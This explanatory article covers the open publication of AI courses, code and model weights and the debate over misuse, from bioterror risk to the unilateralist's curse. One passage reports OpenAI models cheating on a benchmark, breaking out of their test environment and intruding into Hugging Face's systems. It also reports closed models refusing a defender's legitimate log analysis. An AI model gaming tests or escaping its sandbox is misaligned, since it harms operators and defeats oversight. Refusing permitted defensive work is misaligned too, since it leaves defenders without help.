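# Open publication of AI courses, code and models, and the risk of misuse

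## What is published, and what each part lets people do

Open publication of artificial intelligence (AI) means giving the public free use of the knowledge and materials behind AI systems. Universities post lecture courses, researchers post papers, and companies post code, datasets and, increasingly, finished models that anyone can download. Much of the field developed through this practice. It has become contentious as AI systems have grown more capable, because materials that help a student or a small business can also help someone who wants to break into computers or make a weapon. Some people conclude that publication needs limits, while others think secrecy would do more harm.

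The argument over open publication is hard to follow without knowing what each release contains. A lecture course and a downloadable model are both forms of open publication, but a stranger can do far more with the model, and much sooner.

### Training, fine-tuning and safeguards

The dispute centres on large language models, the kind of system behind ChatGPT. Krywko (2026), in *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*, describes such a model as an enormous collection of numbers. These numbers are its parameters, or weights. During training, developers run vast amounts of text through the model while an algorithm adjusts these billions or trillions of numbers until the model predicts text well and can generate its own. The final values hold much of what the model has learned, and developers can save them as ordinary files.

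Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on chosen data. Because the model's parameters already work, fine-tuning needs only a small fraction of the data and computing used in the original training. A law firm might fine-tune a model on its own contracts. Developers also fine-tune their models before release to make them answer questions helpfully and refuse dangerous requests.

A trained refusal of this kind is a safeguard, meaning anything intended to stop a model from helping with harm. Other safeguards operate outside the model, such as filters that scan questions and answers, or staff who close abusive accounts. A developer can enforce those only on computers it controls. Trained refusals are part of the weights, so they remain when the weights are copied, but anyone who has the weights can retrain the model to stop refusing.

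### From courses to hosted access

Courses are the oldest and least controversial form of publication. A student learns the mathematics and programming, and can finish by training a small model on an ordinary computer. Sebastian Raschka, a researcher, offers courses and a guide called *LLMs From Scratch* on his website. The student still lacks nearly everything that costs money, as well as experience running a training job at full scale.

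Papers contain newer knowledge, which can spread quickly. One example is the "mixture of experts" design, in which a model saves computing by activating only the most relevant part of its parameters for each piece of text. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for a US congressional commission, credits the R1 model from the Chinese company DeepSeek with popularising the design's use at large scale in open models, though DeepSeek did not invent it. The design is now standard among leading developers. Papers also leave out a good deal. Luong notes that companies have strong incentives to keep their training know-how, the design of their infrastructure and the make-up of their data secret.

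Training code fills part of that gap. A training run across thousands of graphics processing units (GPUs, the chips that do most AI computing) inevitably has hardware failures, and the software has to recover from them without losing expensive work. Engineers who can download tested code avoid much of the work of building that software themselves. The Beijing company Moonshot AI published three pieces of its training infrastructure when it released its Kimi K3 model in July 2026, according to *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model* (Lv, 2026). Anyone who downloads such code still needs chips and training data.

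Public datasets spare their users some of the work of collecting and cleaning text on the scale that training requires. By Luong's figures, Alibaba trained its Qwen3-Max model on 36 trillion tokens (words or parts of words). Leading American companies go well beyond the public web. They use search results and social media feeds, buy labelled data, and convert microfilm and physical archives into usable text. Little of this data is published. *Beyond DeepSeek* (Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, 2025) profiles four prominent Chinese model families and records open weights, architecture and code for all four, but describes the sharing of training data as uncommon in the field generally.

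Weights are the result of training, so someone who has them can run the model without training it or needing a dataset. They need only a large enough machine and the modest skill to set it up. They can also fine-tune the model and use it where nobody else sees their questions.

With hosted access, the user receives the model's answers but not the model itself. The developer runs the model on its own servers, and customers reach it through an app or an application programming interface (API), which lets other software send requests. Most people use AI this way, and it is the only public route to the most capable systems. The user does not need hardware that can run the model, but depends on the developer, which can monitor requests, refuse them or end the service.

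Once a model's weights are public, though, companies other than its developer can host it. Artificial Analysis' *开放权重模型比较*, a running comparison of open-weight models, lists eighteen providers for Moonshot's current flagship. Someone who cannot afford the hardware can therefore rent the model from a company that didn't develop it, under whatever rules that company sets.

### Open-weight, open-source and closed models

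Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) places AI systems on a spectrum from closed to open-source. People can query closed models, such as Claude and ChatGPT, but cannot download them. Open-weight models are in the middle. Anyone can download, run and modify their trained parameters, or weights, but the maker may keep the data and much of the method private. Makers of open-source models disclose the weights, the training data and the training code.

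Everyday usage blurs this distinction. People's Daily's *China's homegrown large models power the global open-source ecosystem* (2026) explains that "open source", applied to AI models, primarily means open weights. In *Beyond the Binary*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) object that the label often overstates how transparent a release is, because outsiders cannot reproduce a model without its training code and data. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition for software, has issued a stricter definition for AI, but researchers still disagree about how much disclosure the term should require.

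Open-weight releases leave out the training data, which is a serious loss for an auditor who wants to know what went into a model. The omission matters much less for misuse, because a person who wants to repurpose a model needs its weights, which open-weight and open-source releases both provide in full.

Licences can bind companies that someone can sue, but they are unlikely to deter a criminal. DeepSeek released R1 under the MIT License, which permits almost anything. Moonshot's licence for its earlier Kimi K2 added one condition, that any product with more than 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue display the model's name (Willison, 2026, *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*). Meta prohibited military use of its Llama models, but Özcan and colleagues point to allegations that the models served Chinese military purposes anyway.

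### Building a model and using one

Arguments about openness often conflate the difficulty of building a capable model with the difficulty of using one somebody else has built. Building one takes chips, data, specialised staff and a great deal of money (the costs are in a later section). Using a finished model takes some competence and either suitable hardware or an account with a service that rents it.

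Publishing a model's weights lets other people use and adapt the model without doing most of the work of building it. Singapore's national AI programme chose Alibaba's Qwen as the base for its flagship language model, and by March 2026 Luong had counted more than 100,000 derivatives of Qwen models on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models. Hardly any of the people who made those derivatives could have trained the original. They still could not build its successor from scratch, but most uses, including harmful ones, don't require that.

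Courses and code lower the same barrier slowly, by increasing the number of people who can do the work. Meinhardt and colleagues attribute China's present strength partly to education policies and public research funding that produced a deep pool of engineers. Building that pool took many years and an industry to employ them. A person who finishes an online course is more skilled but still lacks a data centre.

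Larger models are much harder to run. The weights of Moonshot's Kimi K3 come to 1.56 terabytes. A standard data-centre GPU such as Nvidia's H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so holding the model would take about twenty of them. Developers also publish models with around a billion parameters that run on a smartphone. Qwen3.8 27B, with 27 billion parameters, can fit on a powerful desktop machine in compressed form, but it scores 20 on Artificial Analysis's index of general ability, against 46 for Moonshot's best model. Few individuals can run the strongest open-weight models at home, though many can rent access to them.

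### Why a release cannot be undone

Özcan and colleagues write that open-weight models come with "no undo button". Weights are files, which people can copy indefinitely. If a closed model is found to give dangerous help, its developer can change the model on its servers, add a filter or withdraw the service, and this affects every user at once. The developer of an open-weight model can delete its own copy from Hugging Face, but copies on private machines keep working without any connection to the developer. A corrected version reaches only those who choose to download it, and no one has a full list of who has the old one.

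This permanence is part of the appeal for legitimate users, since no supplier can take away a model they have built a product on. It also means that developers have to take safety precautions before release. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reports that Moonshot removed material on cyberattacks from the training data for K3.1 Pro, the successor to K3, so that the release would not push the limits of what freely available models can do. On Moonshot's own test of exploiting real software flaws, the released model solved 81% of tasks, compared with 90.5% for a version trained without the cuts, 85.7% for a rival model from DeepSeek and 33.3% for K3. The cuts therefore removed only a small part of the improvement over K3.

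### A short history of releases

OpenAI hesitated to publish its language model GPT-2 in 2019 and released it in stages. Open weights became a movement with Meta's Llama in 2023. Meta offered the weights only to researchers who applied, but within about a week someone had posted them publicly online. Meta released later versions openly. According to Meinhardt and colleagues, many Chinese laboratories, hurrying to respond to ChatGPT, initially built their own models on Llama.

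DeepSeek released R1, a model with 671 billion parameters trained to reason step by step, on 20 January 2025. Its efficiency shocked investors so much that the chipmaker Nvidia lost more value in a single day than any other company in US stock market history. DeepSeek also published smaller models, from 1.5 to 70 billion parameters, which it had trained on R1's outputs to imitate its reasoning, a method called distillation. These models were cheaper to run.

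OpenAI released open weights again in August 2025 with gpt-oss. That December, the larger version of gpt-oss was the top-ranked American open model on Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard based on users' votes. Meinhardt and colleagues counted 22 releases from five Chinese laboratories above it. They caution that developers can game such leaderboards, but gaming seems unlikely to explain all of so wide a gap.

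Moonshot unveiled Kimi K3 on 17 July 2026 and published its weights ten days later. At 2.8 trillion parameters, it was the largest open-weight model yet. *China reshapes global AI landscape with trillion-parameter open-weight models* (2026), a report by the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, cites an Artificial Analysis ranking that placed K3 third in overall intelligence, behind closed models from Anthropic and OpenAI.

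### Who publishes the strongest models today

Moonshot still leads. It released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which still has 2.8 trillion parameters, about 104 billion of them active at a time, on 4 November 2026 (TechNode, *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights*, 2026). The table gives Artificial Analysis's scores for the model and some of its main competitors.

| Model | Developer | Country | Parameters (active) | Score |
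|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot AI | China | 2.8 trillion (104 billion) | 46 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | DeepSeek | China | 552 billion (16 billion) | 33 |
| GLM-5.3 | Z.ai | China | 753 billion (40 billion) | 32 |
| Inkling 2 Small | Thinking Machines | United States | 594 billion (17 billion) | 31 |
| MiMo-V2.6-Pro | Xiaomi | China | 1 trillion (42 billion) | 30 |
| Mistral Large 4 | Mistral | France | 1.1 trillion (52 billion) | 26 |

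These scores predate Amazon Ergo. Amazon (2026) released Ergo's weights on 1 December, saying that customers wanted to run models on their own hardware and adapt them with their own data. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) uses a different scale, on which the best closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, scores 368, Kimi K3.1 Pro scores 337, and Ergo, the best American open-weight model, scores 323. Raschka puts Kimi about three months behind the best closed models. OpenAI and Google also publish open-weight models but keep their most capable systems closed.

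Chinese models also lead in use, as far as it can be measured. Xinhua cites Hugging Face data showing that they made up 41% of downloads over the past year. Axios reported in *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) that the five most-used models in July 2026 on OpenRouter, a marketplace for hundreds of AI systems, were all Chinese and open-weight. Neither measure covers models that people run privately.

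### Why Chinese developers chose open weights

A shortage of chips is one reason Chinese laboratories publish their models' weights. The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since 2022, and Chinese laboratories have less computing power both to train models and to serve customers. Three days after unveiling K3, Moonshot had to stop accepting new subscriptions because demand had exceeded its capacity. Kyle Chan, a Brookings fellow whom Krywko interviewed, argues that publishing the weights turns other companies' data centres into a distribution network for the model. Moonshot can still sell subscriptions and API access itself.

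Krywko notes that the chip restrictions are only part of the explanation. Alibaba, China's leading cloud provider, also publishes its models, partly because businesses that adopt Qwen may then buy its cloud services. Meinhardt and colleagues add that open releases give researchers credibility abroad, and that successful open models put pressure on competitors to follow. Baidu, whose chief executive had been among China's strongest advocates of proprietary models, released its Ernie 4.5 models openly in June 2025. It is still uncertain whether open publication will be profitable for these companies.

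The Chinese state has encouraged the trend but did not start all of it. China's 2017 national AI plan promoted open source, and its diplomats now present open models as a fairer alternative to American export controls and closed systems. However, DeepSeek seems to have succeeded with little or no direct state support. Luong leaves open whether China's approach reflects a real preference or necessity.

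Official support also has limits. In a July 2026 speech, Xi Jinping called for openness and sharing, but Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, points out that Xi's next point was the need for security and control. Webster thinks Beijing has not yet decided how to balance the two. Meinhardt and colleagues think a serious AI incident could lead the government to restrict open releases quickly, though in late 2025 they saw no sign that it was about to do so.

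## The case that small groups are the main threat and publication should be limited

Because nobody can withdraw a downloadable model, a release also reaches the few people who would use it to kill on a large scale. Those who want publication limited are mainly concerned about small-group misuse, meaning deliberate harm with AI by individuals or groups that are not states. They reason that some people want to cause mass harm but nearly all of them lack the ability, which AI can supply. Threats of retaliation, which restrain governments, often do not restrain these people. An attack therefore becomes more likely each time capable AI reaches more people.

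### Motive and ability

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), uses the term "apocalyptic residual" for people who would act to destroy civilisation even if it badly harmed them. Their motives might be ideological hatred, revenge, extortion, delusion or curiosity. His main reason for thinking such people exist is that human beings vary so much that a large enough population will include someone willing to do almost anything, however self-defeating. He has no count of them, but judges it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to this group, which would mean over 8,000 people worldwide.

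Very few individuals or small groups have killed on a large scale. Dario Amodei, in *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), thinks this is because few people have both the motive and the ability. Someone able to release a plague today probably has a doctorate in molecular biology, a disciplined temperament and a good career to lose. Amodei names some exceptions, including the mathematician Theodore Kaczynski, who evaded the FBI for nearly twenty years while carrying out bombings, and the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, which released sarin nerve gas in the Tokyo subway in 1995 and killed 14 people. Seiichi Endo, who had trained in virology at Kyoto University, also tried to produce anthrax and Ebola for Aum but failed.

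Amodei expects AI to "break the correlation between ability and motive". He worries less about a model reciting facts than about it guiding an average person through a long technical process, correcting mistakes over weeks or months as a support technician would. A "disturbed loner" could then have a virologist's abilities without a virologist's reasons for restraint. He considers biology the worst case but extends the point to any field where great destruction currently takes great skill. Amodei runs Anthropic, which sells closed models and competes with open-weight ones, so he has a commercial interest in this conclusion.

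Studies of terrorists seem to contradict Amodei, since many are fairly well educated. He replies that this is to be expected if attacks are difficult, because only capable people succeed. Their education is therefore little evidence of how many less capable people would attack if they could. He points out that school shootings take little skill and that people without much skill do commit them.

### Why deterrence is not enough

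A government that attacks another can expect retaliation. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* that rival states can similarly restrain one another by threatening to sabotage dangerous AI projects. (Hendrycks is an AI safety researcher, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang founded Scale AI.) They do not expect such threats to work on terrorist groups and small pariah states, which are less predictable. They say governments cannot count on influencing the intentions of these "rogue actors" and so must limit their capabilities. Bostrom thinks deterrence would fail for a sufficiently destructive technology even if every attacker were certain to be caught, because some would not care.

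This reasoning leads Hendrycks and colleagues to rank public release above espionage as a danger. Theft by a rival superpower would give one more government the weights of a model that can help make weapons of mass destruction, whereas publication would also give them to terrorists, who are far more likely to make biological weapons. Amodei gives a more general reason for watching small actors, which is that when attack is easier than defence, an attacker can cause destruction without being stronger than everyone else. Defenders then have to worry about the most numerous attackers, who are mostly small. Amodei also fears that someone strong enough could seize power, a danger covered in a later section.

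The argument depends on attackers having the advantage. Hendrycks and colleagues think attackers have it in the cases that matter most. A pathogen can spread faster than anyone can develop and distribute a vaccine, and power and water systems often run software that operators leave unpatched for years. Hendrycks and colleagues would let a technology spread freely if it favours defenders, and restrict it if it favours attackers and could cause a catastrophe. Supporters of open publication disagree with them about which category AI belongs in.

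### The "easy nukes" thought experiment

Bostrom's best-known illustration begins in 1933, when the physicist Leo Szilard conceived of a nuclear chain reaction. An atomic bomb requires several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to produce. Bostrom asks what would have happened if a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery had been enough.

Szilard would have wanted to keep the discovery secret, but he could not have persuaded other physicists to stop publishing without telling them why, which would have spread the secret. If he had convinced the US government to ban nuclear physics research, the physicists who lost their jobs would have speculated about the reason, and some would have worked it out. Scientists abroad would have made the discovery independently. Confiscating the ingredients would also have failed, because glass, metal and batteries are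 everywhere. In the outcome Bostrom calls optimistic, people have abandoned the cities and live without electricity or glass, under constant surveillance, with summary execution for possessing banned materials.

Humanity avoided this because of a fact of physics that nobody knew in advance. Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn, with no way to put one back. His vulnerable world hypothesis is that the urn contains a "black ball", meaning that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals from acting, no authority can reliably solve global problems, and people's motives vary widely. He defines devastation as the death of at least 15% of the world's population or a fall of more than half in global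 output lasting over a decade. Bostrom calls the hypothesis an open question and says only that it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

A more destructive weapon can threaten civilisation even if it is harder to make. Bostrom thinks most cities would survive if five semi-skilled people needed a year to build one small nuclear bomb. If the same team could spend the year making a pathogen that kills billions from a single release, civilisation would probably fall within a few years, because only one team would have to succeed. Supporters of the argument often focus on biology for this reason.

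Bostrom's paper gives secrecy only limited support. He calls censorship a stopgap at best, since others can rediscover what one person withholds. Delay can still be useful. A new technology may at first need special equipment and skills, so for some years only a small group can misuse it. Governments can screen that group and use the time to prepare defences.

### Applying the argument to open weights

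Seger, Dreksler and colleagues made a version of this case in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023), when Meta's Llama 2 was new. They accepted that open release had so far done more good than harm, and that existing models were arguably not yet extremely dangerous. But they expected that some models would soon be too risky to release openly, "at least initially". Developers might publish them later, once society had become more resilient.

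Seger and colleagues recognised that few people then had the skills and computing power to modify a strong model. They thought a graduate-level course in machine learning would teach enough for fine-tuning, and noted that doctoral enrolment and online tutorials were increasing the number of people who could do it. Publishing courses and weights together therefore gives more people both the skills to adapt a model and a model to adapt. Misuse would not always require much computing power, either. Someone attacking critical infrastructure, for example, might need a model to find only one serious software flaw.

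### The nonproliferation analogy

Governments have kept weapons of mass destruction from most of the world by controlling what goes into them, and Hendrycks and colleagues want to treat AI similarly. States track shipments of enriched uranium and plutonium, and an informal group of countries, the Australia Group, coordinates export controls against chemical and biological weapons. For AI, Hendrycks and colleagues propose tracking advanced chips, guarding the weights of the most capable models, and putting safeguards on the services the public uses. They also propose an international agreement not to release the weights of any model that matches an expert virologist.

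Hendrycks and colleagues think rivals could agree to this out of self-interest. After the Soviet Union collapsed, the United States helped Russia contain its unsecured uranium and chemical weapons, because neither government wanted terrorists to have them. Hendrycks and colleagues want security good enough to stop well-resourced terrorists, and employees who would leak model weights on principle. They do not aim to keep the weights from other superpowers, because they consider that implausible.

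The analogy with nuclear weapons fits chips better than it fits published models. Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, recalls that the weapons designer Ted Taylor considered one crude bomb design so simple that he refused to describe it. A lack of plutonium, which is hard to make and controlled by governments, would stop an amateur. A person who downloads model weights faces no comparable shortage, and no inventory would reveal the copy.

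Hendrycks and colleagues focus on chips partly because chips, unlike algorithms and data, are physical. But a shortage of chips hinders people who train models far more than people who use them. Seger and colleagues estimated that Llama 2's largest version cost between $1.7 million and $3.4 million to train, while the hardware to run it rented for about $4 an hour. Users of today's much larger models can still rent access. Chip controls can therefore delay the next powerful model, but they do little about one whose weights are already public.

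Biological weapons are a closer precedent because some of the controls on them cover information. Researchers do not openly share protocols for making such weapons, and Hendrycks and colleagues warn that a published "cookbook" would be "irreversibly proliferated". Controls on this information, like controls on model weights, stop working once anyone publishes it.

### The arithmetic of many able people

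The chance of an attack rises with the number of people able to carry one out. Suppose N people can carry out an attack, and each has the same small chance p of attempting one and succeeding within some period. Each person's chance of not doing so is 1 − p. If they act independently, the chance that none of them succeeds is (1 − p)^N, so the chance of at least one successful attack is 1 − (1 − p)^N. The table sets p at one in a million.

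| Able people (N) | Expected number of attacks | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 1% |
| 100,000 | 0.1 | 9.5% |
| 1,000,000 | 1 | 63% |
| 10,000,000 | 10 | over 99.9% |

The risk at first grows almost in proportion to the number of people able to cause harm, and then approaches certainty. It grows in the same way over time. If each able person has a one-in-a-million chance per year of causing harm, 100,000 of them produce the same 63% risk over ten years that a million produce in one. Keeping the number down therefore leaves more time to build defences, but the benefit lasts only if people use it.

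One in a million is an illustrative value for p, which nobody has measured. Bostrom's one in a million is a different quantity, the share of people who have the motive, whether or not they would try and succeed.

The formula assumes that people act independently, and they may not. Amodei observes that murderers follow fads, with serial killing common in the 1970s and 1980s and mass shootings later. Copying makes attacks cluster, so the same average number of attacks leaves more periods with none and some with several. Uncertainty about p has a similar effect. Suppose there is a 10% chance that p is one in 100,000 and a 90% chance that it is zero. The average is still one in a million, and a million able people still produce one expected attack, but the chance of any attack is now 10% instead of 63%. Someone who doubts that the motive exists should therefore assign a much lower probability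 to an attack than the table gives, even if the expected harm is unchanged.

The formula also gives everyone the same p, but if experts have more to lose, as Amodei theorizes, p is lower for them than for newcomers. For example, if p is one in ten million for each of 100,000 experts, the total risk is about 1%. Adding 900,000 newcomers with a p of one in a million raises the total to about 60%, so ten times as many people produce sixty times the risk. The formula could instead overstate the risk that newcomers add if they lack the patience for a long project.

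The most important assumption for publication is that access to a model gives people the ability to carry out an attack. N counts only the people who could complete one, and they may be a small share of those who download a model. If one user in a hundred could complete an attack, N is 10,000 for a million users and the risk is 1%.

Bostrom estimates that halving the apocalyptic residual would reduce the risk from an easy weapon by only 5% or 10%, because nobody knows whether devastation would take one malicious user or many thousands. If the required number is equally likely to fall anywhere across three to six powers of ten, halving the number of malicious users covers only about 0.3 of one power. Bostrom applies this to motives, but halving the number of people with access would do no better. A restriction would have to reduce access by a factor of ten or a hundred to make a large difference.

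### Why one mistaken developer is enough

Limits on publication also have to work when well-meaning developers disagree. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, consider a group in which each member can take some action alone, and does so only if he or she believes it serves the common good. If the action is harmful, it still goes ahead if even one member wrongly judges it beneficial. They call this the unilateralist's curse. It resembles the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder has often overestimated what the item is worth.

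In the model, each person's estimate equals the true value plus a random error. When the true value is one standard deviation below zero, a single person has about a 16% chance of thinking it is positive. With four people, the chance that at least one does so is about 50%. The formula is the same as for attackers, except that p is now a developer's chance of error. If 20 developers could each release a dangerous model, and each has a 5% chance of wrongly judging it safe, the chance that at least one releases it is 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64%. For six developers, it is 26%.

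The risk also depends on whether developers err independently. Developers who rely on the same safety test will tend to make the same mistake, and if their errors coincided completely, the risk would stay at 5%. The curse also does not imply that releasing a model is harmful. When a release would do good, having many developers helps, because one overly cautious company cannot prevent it.

Bostrom and colleagues suggest that people in this position share their evidence, demand a larger expected benefit before acting, or defer to a group decision such as a vote or a law. But if each country makes its own laws, the most optimistic government determines the outcome. Strong open-weight models now come from China, the United States and France, so a limit in one of those countries would leave the decision with the others.

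Bostrom and colleagues themselves raise the objection that, historically, much progress came from people who ignored their peers. For example, Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which revealed how badly the Vietnam War was going, although most colleagues with the same access would presumably have refused. An online essay, *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, emphasizes this concession. Bostrom and colleagues answer that successes may be easier to remember than failures. They add that scholars in the past were often too deferential, so a bias towards acting alone could have helped then without helping now, when science rewards originality.

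Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, explains why the curse does little damage in many fields. A chemist who finds a promising drug with possible side effects should usually pass it on, because later trials exist to catch the danger. He thinks the curse matters most for rare disasters, poorly regulated activities and new technologies, and he gives future AI as an example of all three. Publishing model weights fits his account well, since no later testing can recall the model.

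### Objections to the logic

Critics can point out that very few people have ever attempted mass killing, even though ordinary means of doing it have long been available. Amodei considers a version of this the best objection to his view. Unskilled attackers may not want to use biology, because a pathogen could infect them, is hard to aim at particular people and does not suit the military fantasies many of them have. They may also lack the patience for a process that takes months. He replies that motives change, that ideological terrorists such as the 9/11 hijackers do plan for long periods, and that one successful attack would be enough. He thinks an attack is unlikely to come as soon as the means become widespread, but he sees a serious risk if millions of people have them for several years.

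The historical record cannot settle this, because attacks would be rare whether few people wanted them or many wanted them but could not carry them out. School shootings show that some people will kill when it takes little skill, but they are weaker evidence that the same people would kill millions. The reply that one success is enough is correct about the consequences, but it does not show that p is large enough to matter.

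Others object that someone with excellent instructions may still lack the materials, equipment and tacit knowledge (practical skill learned by doing) needed to carry them out. Amodei answers that interactive help from a model could replace some of that skill, by finding out what went wrong and suggesting the next step. A later section examines the biological evidence for this claim. If he is wrong, millions of downloads might add very few people to N.

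The objection that this argument has no stopping point is harder to answer with evidence. Chemistry degrees, programming courses and public libraries all increase what people can do. If every increase in ability raises the danger, the argument seems to justify restricting general education. Its proponents reject that conclusion. Bostrom writes that halting all technological development would itself be an existential catastrophe. He favours giving up only especially dangerous lines of work, such as using lasers to enrich uranium, which might make nuclear power slightly cheaper but would also make bombs easier to build. Amodei also rejects giving up whole areas of technology. Hendrycks and colleagues draw the line at expert-level virology, and Seger and colleagues make recommendations about models, not teaching.

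These replies do set a limit on what should be restricted. One can compare the harm a publication makes possible with the good it does, and a chemistry course passes that test easily. But they also weaken the original argument, because someone who wants to restrict a release now has to show that it adds a serious danger beyond what people can already do, not just that it gives more people more ability.

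The argument can also support measures that go well beyond limiting publication. If a catastrophic capability becomes common, withholding the next model will not help, and Bostrom concludes that only far more effective policing could protect civilisation. He imagines everyone wearing a "freedom tag" with cameras and microphones, while software monitors them for suspicious behaviour. He says almost nothing about the drawbacks because he thinks people already know them well. The economist Robin Hanson, in a reply also titled *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, objects that anyone looking for new advantages of stronger government should also look for new disadvantages.

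Nielsen describes a rival view, the "Friendly World Hypothesis", which holds that even with institutions as weak as today's, humanity is extremely unlikely to acquire capabilities that make its own destruction nearly inevitable. He implicitly held this view for most of his life, along with the principle that society should pursue basic science openly and restrict only clearly harmful applications. Bostrom's hypothesis has made him doubt that the principle should hold forever, but he does not know what should replace it, or when.

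## The case that open publication makes people safer

Supporters of open publication mostly accept that some people will misuse AI. But they expect far more people to use it to protect themselves and others, and think these people need models they can examine, adapt and run without a company's permission. In *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment*, Howard (2023) compares the question to older ones about whether everyone should have an education or a vote. Most societies once restricted both to an elite, and he thinks they gained by trusting the public.

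The most prominent recent statement of this view is the open letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*. Twenty-five companies and organisations published it on 24 July 2026, when the US government was considering a ban on Chinese open-weight models.

### The arguments in the letter

The signatories argue that closed models can fail in ways outsiders cannot detect, whereas many researchers can look for vulnerabilities in a published model and develop safeguards. Someone with the weights can observe the calculations inside the model and retrain it to see which safeguards survive, without needing permission from a company that might dislike the results.

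The signatories add that attackers already use advanced AI, so defenders need models with comparable abilities to detect attacks, simulate them and respond.

They also warn that when many organisations depend on one closed model, a breach, an outage or a government order can affect all of them at once. In the summer of 2026, US export controls forced Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models offline for nearly three weeks, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island*. A company running a downloaded model would have kept access to it. The example is imperfect because Anthropic's customers could turn to OpenAI or Google. Open weights can also spread a weakness, since a fault in Qwen may persist in many of the models derived from it.

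The remaining arguments in the letter concern prosperity more than safety. Startups, universities and public bodies can build on a published model without training one themselves or paying top prices for every task. Competition among developers, cloud companies and chipmakers lowers costs, and customers keep control of their own data. The signatories ask the government to expand researchers' access to computing, invest in shared datasets and testing tools, and avoid "premature restrictions". They defend distillation as a normal technique but accept targeted legal action against unlawful copying.

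### Who signed, and what they stand to gain

The first signatories of *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* included Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, IBM, Palantir, Mistral, Hugging Face and the Linux Foundation. Constantin (2026), in *Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta back open AI. OpenAI didn't*, noted that the three leading sellers of closed models, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, were missing. Two days earlier, according to Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026), OpenAI had shared Anthropic's wary position, but OpenAI and Google signed over the following weekend. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, reported 235 signatories by 2 August. Microsoft's later copy of the letter lists 273, including Amazon, AMD, Intel and SpaceX but not Anthropic.

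Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) suggests that how a company makes money helps predict its position. Fortune (2026) noted that Nvidia sells chips to anyone who runs a model, so wider adoption increases its sales. Hugging Face has built its business around open models. The chief executives of Microsoft and Palantir have argued that open models running in customers' own data centres will help control costs, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia, Microsoft and other tech giants back open-source AI models* (2026). Replit, which builds products on other companies' models, benefits when those models are cheap and easy to customise, according to Forlini's *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available* (2026).

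OpenAI mostly sells closed models, so its signature is harder to explain by sales. Forlini suggests that OpenAI may fear letting the government decide which models companies can offer. Anthropic's commercial interest is the opposite of Nvidia's, because restrictions on open weights would remove some of Anthropic's cheapest competitors. These interests don't make either side wrong, but many of the 273 signatories are software companies that want inexpensive models, so the length of the list is weak evidence that open release is safe.

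### When a closed model refuses to help a defender

The signatories' best example is a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI models that were trying to cheat on a benchmark broke out of their test environment and into Hugging Face's production systems. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), its staff then used AI to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events as they tried to work out what the intruder had done.

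Hugging Face first sent the logs to closed models. Because the logs were full of real attack commands, the providers' safeguards blocked the requests, unable to distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Fortune later reported that the closed models were Anthropic's Opus and Fable. Hugging Face then switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and ran it on its own machines. This analysis took hours instead of the usual days, and it did not send the attacker's data or the passwords and keys in the logs outside the company.

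Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, told Fortune that it is dangerous to rely on tools that refuse to examine malicious code during an attack. In its own account, the company advises defenders to have a capable model ready to run before an incident, but says its experience is not an argument against safeguards on hosted models.

The case shows that safeguards can obstruct legitimate defence, and that defenders can use a downloadable model instead. It does not show that a downloadable model is the only solution, because a provider could approve security teams in advance and relax its filters for them. Those teams would still have to send their data outside their organisation, however. Hugging Face also had unusual resources. Futurum Group's *NVIDIA's Open Secure AI Alliance Bets Open Models Beat Closed Ones* points out that most companies' security teams lack the chips and technical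 skill to run such a model.

### How far the comparison with open-source software holds

The signatories compare open weights with open-source software, which now supports most of the internet. CSIS's *Defense Priorities in the Open-Source AI Debate*, an earlier brief from a Washington think tank, notes that US Army smartphones, Navy warships and missile-warning satellites run on operating systems derived from open-source Linux. Publishing the code lets many people look for flaws. Howard cites the computer security principle that hiding how a system works is a poor way to protect it.

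Suppose a researcher finds a flaw in a published program that runs websites. She reports it to the maintainers, who rewrite the faulty lines and release a corrected version. Most operators install it, often automatically. Some do not, and attackers may exploit the flaw on their machines, but that risk gives those operators a good reason to update.

Model weights are harder to repair than software. Nobody can find the faulty numbers among billions by reading them, so a developer usually has to train the model further and then test whether the change worked. The larger difference is that the people running a model may not want it repaired. A model that helps people write malware mainly endangers others, so someone who downloaded it for that purpose has no reason to install a version that refuses. The software comparison therefore fails for deliberate misuse, the danger that most worries people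 who want limits on publication.

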